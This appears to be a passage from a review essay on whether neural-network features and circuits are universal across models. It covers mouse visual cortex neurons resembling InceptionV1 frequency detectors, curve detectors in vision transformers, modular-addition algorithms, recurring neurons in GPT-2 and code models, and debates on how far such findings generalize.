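Olah and colleagues also proposed testing universality in biology. If researchers found a feature in artificial networks first and biologists then discovered it in brains, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for the hypothesis. Curve detectors could not provide this evidence because neuroscientists already believed that brains contain them, but some neuroscientists had suggested to the team that high-low frequency detectors might.

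In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues later found something similar in the mouse primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing in the brain. They showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs in gray and recorded thousands of neurons. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict how each neuron would respond to a new image, then used these networks for a form of feature visualization. For each neuron they generated the image predicted to excite it most, along with twenty images that differed from one another as much as possible but had predicted responses at least 85 percent as strong. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. On average, the varied images produced about 75 percent of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction.

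The varied images showed that many neurons divide their patch of the visual field into two parts. The neuron needs a particular pattern in a fixed position in one part, but responds to almost any piece of a preferred texture in the other, however the texture shifts. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They built new images with this two-part design, and the neurons responded to them 86 percent as strongly as to the original varied images. The response was only 31 percent as strong when the texture could shift across the whole patch.

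The two parts also tend to differ in frequency, which links these neurons to InceptionV1. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77 percent preferred finer detail in the texture part and about 5 percent preferred the reverse. The researchers then took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. For 99 percent of the neurons, the image that excited them most contained a boundary between two patterns. The patterns differed only in frequency for 39 percent of the neurons, only in orientation for 22 percent, and in both for 38 percent. In a University of Göttingen press release, co-author Andreas Tolias contrasted these neurons with the classic cells of visual cortex, which respond to edges between light and dark.

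These frequency results are less well supported than the two-part structure, which the researchers confirmed in living mice. They tested the striped images only on the predictive networks. The effect of frequency on individual neurons was also weak. When the researchers put pieces of natural photographs into each part, the median correlation between frequency and predicted response was −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the texture part.

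The mouse neurons do resemble high-low frequency detectors, but only loosely. In InceptionV1, the two groups of inputs respond to fine or coarse detail in general, while the mouse neurons are more selective. Their responses fell to 55 percent when Ding and colleagues replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs, and to 74 percent when they substituted another neuron's preferred texture. The researchers note the similarity in their discussion and cite the Distill article, but they did not measure it. A direct comparison would test whether InceptionV1's fifteen neurons show the same division under the same procedure. The preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), went further, suggesting in its abstract that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems, but the published abstract omits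 that sentence.

The project does not seem to have begun as a test of the Distill prediction. Ding, Tran and colleagues wrote in a 2022 conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, that they aimed to find out what neurons respond to and which changes they ignore. The two groups did have some contact. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn for discussing possible connections with neuroscience, and she co-authored the 2025 and 2026 papers, but not the 2022 abstract.

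It is also unclear how far mice use these neurons to find objects. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* found no texture-independent signals for figures against a background in mouse visual cortex, and found that mice could not separate figure from background independently of texture. These results count against treating the two-part neurons as general detectors of object boundaries, but the neurons could still respond to particular changes in detail.

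The mouse study offers evidence about a feature but almost none about the circuit behind it. To match InceptionV1's circuit, the neurons would have to take input from detectors of fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Ding and colleagues did study wiring, using a dataset that combines recordings of neurons with electron microscope images of their connections. They found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed into them. But their 706 connected pairs involved 570 receiving neurons, so they had traced little more than one input per neuron on average. That is too few to show how the inputs produce the two-part structure.

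## How far the findings carried over to later networks

### The problem of scale

In the 2021 call for proposals, Olah wrote that the main weakness of the circuits approach is that it works on small structures and may not scale to large models. Even the curve circuit has only 50,000 parameters, and a language model with 6.7 billion parameters is 134,000 times as large.

Olah hoped to close the gap by finding structure that explains many neurons at once. The best example was the symmetry within neuron families, which Olah called equivariance. It could make circuits in early vision up to 50 times simpler. Bringing the 6.7-billion-parameter model down to the scale of the curve circuit would take three separate simplifications of that size.

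Nobody had found such structure in language models, so Olah gave hypothetical examples of what success might look like. A few large families might account for most of a model's neurons, with one family storing facts. Or 0.1 percent of a model might handle all its social reasoning, and auditors worried about deception could then focus on that part.

Later networks might share particular features with InceptionV1, such as curve detectors. Curve detectors wouldn't be useful in a language model, but its neurons might still form families. The methods used to study InceptionV1 might also work on networks that share neither its features nor its organization. Evidence on one of these points is only weak evidence on the others.

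### Curves in vision transformers

The Distill team compared only convolutional networks. A vision transformer, by contrast, cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each patch. Each layer adds its results to these lists, and a mechanism called attention passes information between patches.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features found in three vision transformers: a classifier trained with labels; CLIP, which learned from images and their captions; and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and labeled about 6,600 of the features by hand. In the classifier, early features mostly detect colors and lines, and later ones detect objects and their parts.

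The second layer of the classifier contains curve detectors. The researchers repeated a Distill test by plotting each detector's activity against the angle of a curve. They found that each detector responds to a particular angle and that together the detectors cover all angles. They then traced the inputs to a later feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Color-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and curve and line detectors feed the upper-half detector. InceptionV1 assembles its curve detectors in much the same order. The result is also relevant to the old objection that networks built from long series of additions might have no recognizable steps, because these features lie in the residual stream.

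The two findings are less similar than they sound. The explanation of InceptionV1's curve detectors depends on where each weight lies in its grid. The transformer study averages each feature's activity over all the patches and estimates influence without modeling attention, so it shows which features contribute to a curve detector but not how the transformer detects their arrangement.

Some features also reflect the transformer's design. One early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. Others respond to a particular row or column of the image, whatever it contains. The useful units are the autoencoders' features, not neurons. Raters who did not know whether they were looking at features or neurons found the features easier to interpret in every layer. The researchers also built circuits for the classifier's decisions. By their measure, circuits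 of features accounted for 94 percent of its behavior, compared with 61 percent for circuits of neurons.

Tracing circuits was also useful in the new setting. The classifier relied partly on graffiti to recognize freight cars, because the two often appear together in photographs. The researchers found such features in seven categories and removed them. The model became better at telling the real object from things that usually appear with it (its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while its overall accuracy fell by only a tenth of a percentage point.

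### Whether InceptionV1 is unusually easy to interpret

If InceptionV1's neurons were much easier to understand than those of other networks, success in studying it would be weak evidence that the others could be understood too. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether they were easier with more than 1,900 people recruited online. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

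None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. When the example images were photographs, people chose correctly between two new photographs about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The task was easy because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the neuron's activity. Scores fell sharply when the researchers used less extreme ones.

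InceptionV1 did have an advantage when the examples were feature visualizations. With these examples, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images scored higher than every other model except InceptionV1. But researchers had developed the visualization method largely on InceptionV1, and Zimmermann and colleagues could retune only the method's most important settings for each network. They also found that photographs helped people more than visualizations did for every model in the comparison. Feature visualization, the Distill team's preferred method, therefore suits InceptionV1's neurons unusually well, but the neurons do not seem exceptionally easy to interpret.

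### Two algorithms or one

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test because researchers can write down exactly what the networks compute. A popular task is modular addition, in which the sum of a and b starts again from zero when it reaches n, like hours on a clock.

Networks that learn this task represent each number as a point on a circle. The number a sits at the angle θ(a) = 2πfa/n, where f is a whole number that the network settles on in training. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks then combine the two points in different ways. Some add the angles, which gives a new point on the circle at θ(a) + θ(b). Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock. Others add the coordinates of the points, which gives

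(cos θ(a) + cos θ(b), sin θ(a) + sin θ(b))

and they called this the Pizza. Networks with ordinary attention learned the Clock, and networks with a fixed, uniform form of attention learned the Pizza. If a small change in design could lead to a different algorithm on the same data, universality looked doubtful even for toy problems.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute this. They began from earlier evidence that each neuron in the first layer, before its cutoff at zero, computes approximately

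cos(θ(a) + φ) + cos(θ(b) + ψ)

where φ and ψ are offsets particular to that neuron. If the two offsets are equal, the expression can be rewritten as

cos φ · (cos θ(a) + cos θ(b)) − sin φ · (sin θ(a) + sin θ(b))

The two brackets are the coordinates of the Pizza. Neurons that use the same f share these coordinates and differ only in how they mix them, so as a group they represent the Pizza. If the offsets are unrelated, the group represents the two original points separately, and the possible values form a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock cannot arise in either case.

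A neuron with equal offsets fires most when a and b are equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks with n = 59 and recorded which pair of numbers excited each neuron most. The pairs clustered where a equals b, and their distribution was nearly identical for both kinds of attention. The researchers also downloaded a "Clock" network and a "Pizza" network from the 2023 study and found the Pizza's disc in both.

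In one design, networks received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, and formed the torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same class of solution, because flattening the torus in a particular way produces the disc, though a stricter reader could call it a second solution. Their reply removes a prominent counterexample to universality, but it covers one arithmetic task and cannot show that networks trained on photographs or text converge. The shared geometry also appears only when researchers study a whole group of neurons together, so whether networks seem to share a solution depends on the unit of comparison.

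### Neurons that recur across language models

For language models, the simplest test is to train the same design several times from different random starts and look for matching neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They compared every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs across copies. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, and they fell into a small number of families, including some that adjust how certain the model is about the next token.

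In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five versions of GPT-2 through training. They looked for each neuron's best match in a layer of another version. Because two neurons can correlate somewhat by chance, they also measured the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in that layer. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with the best real match was higher by more than 0.5. A quarter of the way through training, 4.7 percent of neurons were universal, and at three quarters, 5.7 percent were. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. At the later stage, it was 11.3 percent with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with a cutoff of 0.6.

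The recurring neurons also seem to matter more. When Nandan and colleagues silenced them, the model's predictions changed substantially, but silencing all the others had little effect. If this result holds, a model can lose about 94 percent of the neurons studied with little harm, which is surprising enough that other researchers should repeat the experiment.

These percentages are low compared with the vision results, where whole families of individual neurons reappeared in networks of different designs. They probably understate what the language models share, because a search for matching neurons misses any feature that two models spread across their neurons in different ways.

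### The same concepts at different depths

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two independently trained models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Programming languages suit this comparison because their grammar defines a fixed list of concepts, such as loops and imports. Wilam tested 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust.

For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in many ways and kept the neurons that fired on all of them. Wilam then removed the neurons that also fired on prompts where the same keyword had no grammatical role, such as the word "for" in a comment. This left the neurons specific to the concept. The share that remained measures how much circuitry in the model is dedicated to that concept.

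The concepts ranked similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust (1 would be perfect agreement). But Qwen's concept-specific neurons were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 of 28, over 60 percent of the way through the model, while DeepSeek's were most prominent around layers 6 and 7 of 32, about 20 percent of the way through. High-low frequency detectors, by contrast, appeared at similar relative depths in all four vision networks. For six Python concepts, including "import" and "break", Qwen's circuits expanded suddenly in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's stayed almost empty until about layer 10 and then grew steadily.

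Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for where or how they process it. This is a broad conclusion from two models, and Wilam limits the claims to this comparison. The models are similar in how much circuitry each concept gets, but they could still be computing different things. Wilam found that concepts with less ambiguous keywords tend to get more dedicated neurons, and this ambiguity comes from the programming language, so any model would encounter it. The pattern appeared only at the strictest of three thresholds for calling a neuron active. The causal tests cover only Qwen and Python, where silencing the neurons had the predicted effect clearly for four of the seven concepts reported, weakly for two, and not at all for "break".

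### What counts as the same circuit

Even within one model, circuits that look different may perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees the sequence A B C D, later sees A B C, and should predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. An automated method then removed connections that had little effect on the answer, leaving the circuit. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models.

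The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with tokens of the same frequency. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance. The differences may therefore not mean that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. The extraction method seems to find one of many adequate sets of connections, and small differences in the input can change which one it finds.

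Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules used different components, and found that the tests distinguished them. They also showed that a common, more lenient way of testing circuits can hide the problem. The lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those that the circuit-finding method removed, and it raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

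Each of these comparisons was within a single model, so they don't show that different models share a mechanism. But they do weaken one kind of evidence against a shared mechanism, because a difference in wiring between two networks could come from the extraction method.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no theory of when a finding about one model instance extends to another. A psychologist who tests a sample of people can say which population they represent. Interpretability researchers usually cannot say this about the models they study, and the available models are a poor sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. Trott proposes comparing components in five respects:

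- function: whether they do the same job
- position: whether they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth
- development: whether they form at the same point in training
- relations: whether they connect to other components in the same way
- configuration: whether they occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activity

Trott argues that two circuits need only match in function to be called the same, but that the claim is stronger if they also match in other respects. The case is strong for high-low frequency detectors, which match across networks in function, relative position and the groups of neurons that feed them.

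In a trial on four sizes of Pythia language model, with nine training runs of each, Trott looked for attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that draw information from other tokens. The heads Trott was looking for appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every run, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation in how strongly they attended to the previous token. Larger models developed them slightly earlier. Their positions were much less consistent, and even among runs of the smallest model, some had them in layer 3 and others in layer 4. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, with a simple behavior and closely related models, and did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

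### One best representation or shared constraints

Researchers have also studied too narrow a range of models to establish how widely the findings apply. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the overwhelming majority of work in the field now concerns transformers. This work therefore rarely separates what is true of transformers from what is true of neural networks in general. The Distill study had the same limitation with convolutional networks.

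In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that different networks converge on similar representations. They cite evidence that this happens across different designs, tasks and even types of data, and that the similarity grows as models become larger and more capable. For instance, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They argue that if many different systems behave alike, the cause should lie in what the systems have in common, and a theory of that cause should be simpler than a full description of any one system. They suspect that much of the cause is structure in the data.

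Simon and colleagues add that nobody knows how far the convergence extends, and that the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it. The theory they have in mind would predict broad statistics of training and representations, but would not by itself explain what a particular neuron detects. They compare their theory to physics and interpretability to biology.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) call the claim of universality premature. "Umwelt" means the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, and its vision is no less correct than human vision. Bosch and colleagues argue that a network's design, data and objectives similarly determine what it represents, and that two networks will share representations where these constraints overlap. On this view, a network that recognizes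 dog breeds and one that finds tumors should represent different things, and neither is closer to a correct picture of the world.

The two positions are closer than they seem, since both attribute similarity partly to shared structure in the data. Bosch and colleagues mainly oppose the stronger claim that all capable systems approach a single best representation and that any differences between them are errors. *Zoom In* did not claim this, and its version of universality could hold simply because models learn from similar data. Almost any result can be explained by constraints after the fact, so a test would require researchers to predict which features should disappear when a particular constraint changes. For instance, they could predict whether high-low frequency detectors still form in networks trained only on images without blurred backgrounds.

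### The case for studying one model in depth

Some studies of a single model are useful to the people who use that model, whether or not the findings generalize. Olah's example was an analysis of CLIP that found neurons related to religion, age, mental health, pregnancy and other personal characteristics. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Work on bias in machine learning tends to focus on a few categories, such as race and gender, so auditors might not have thought to test for many of these characteristics.

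*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, continued this kind of work on a single language model at Anthropic. Simon and colleagues list it among the studies that found interpretable mechanisms in large models.

By studying one network closely, researchers also learn what to look for in others. The vision transformer researchers could test for curve detectors because the Distill team had already worked out how such detectors respond and what feeds into them. But the dispute over modular addition shows the risk of studying networks closely without comparing enough of them. The claim that there were two separate algorithms stood until researchers examined hundreds of trained models in a different way.

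Trott argues that even if software could quickly find the circuits in any new model, researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble and differ from one another. This is a reply to the objection that such software would remove the need to generalize from old models. The software only partly exists. The method for vision transformers traces a circuit in seconds, but people had to label its 6,600 features by hand.
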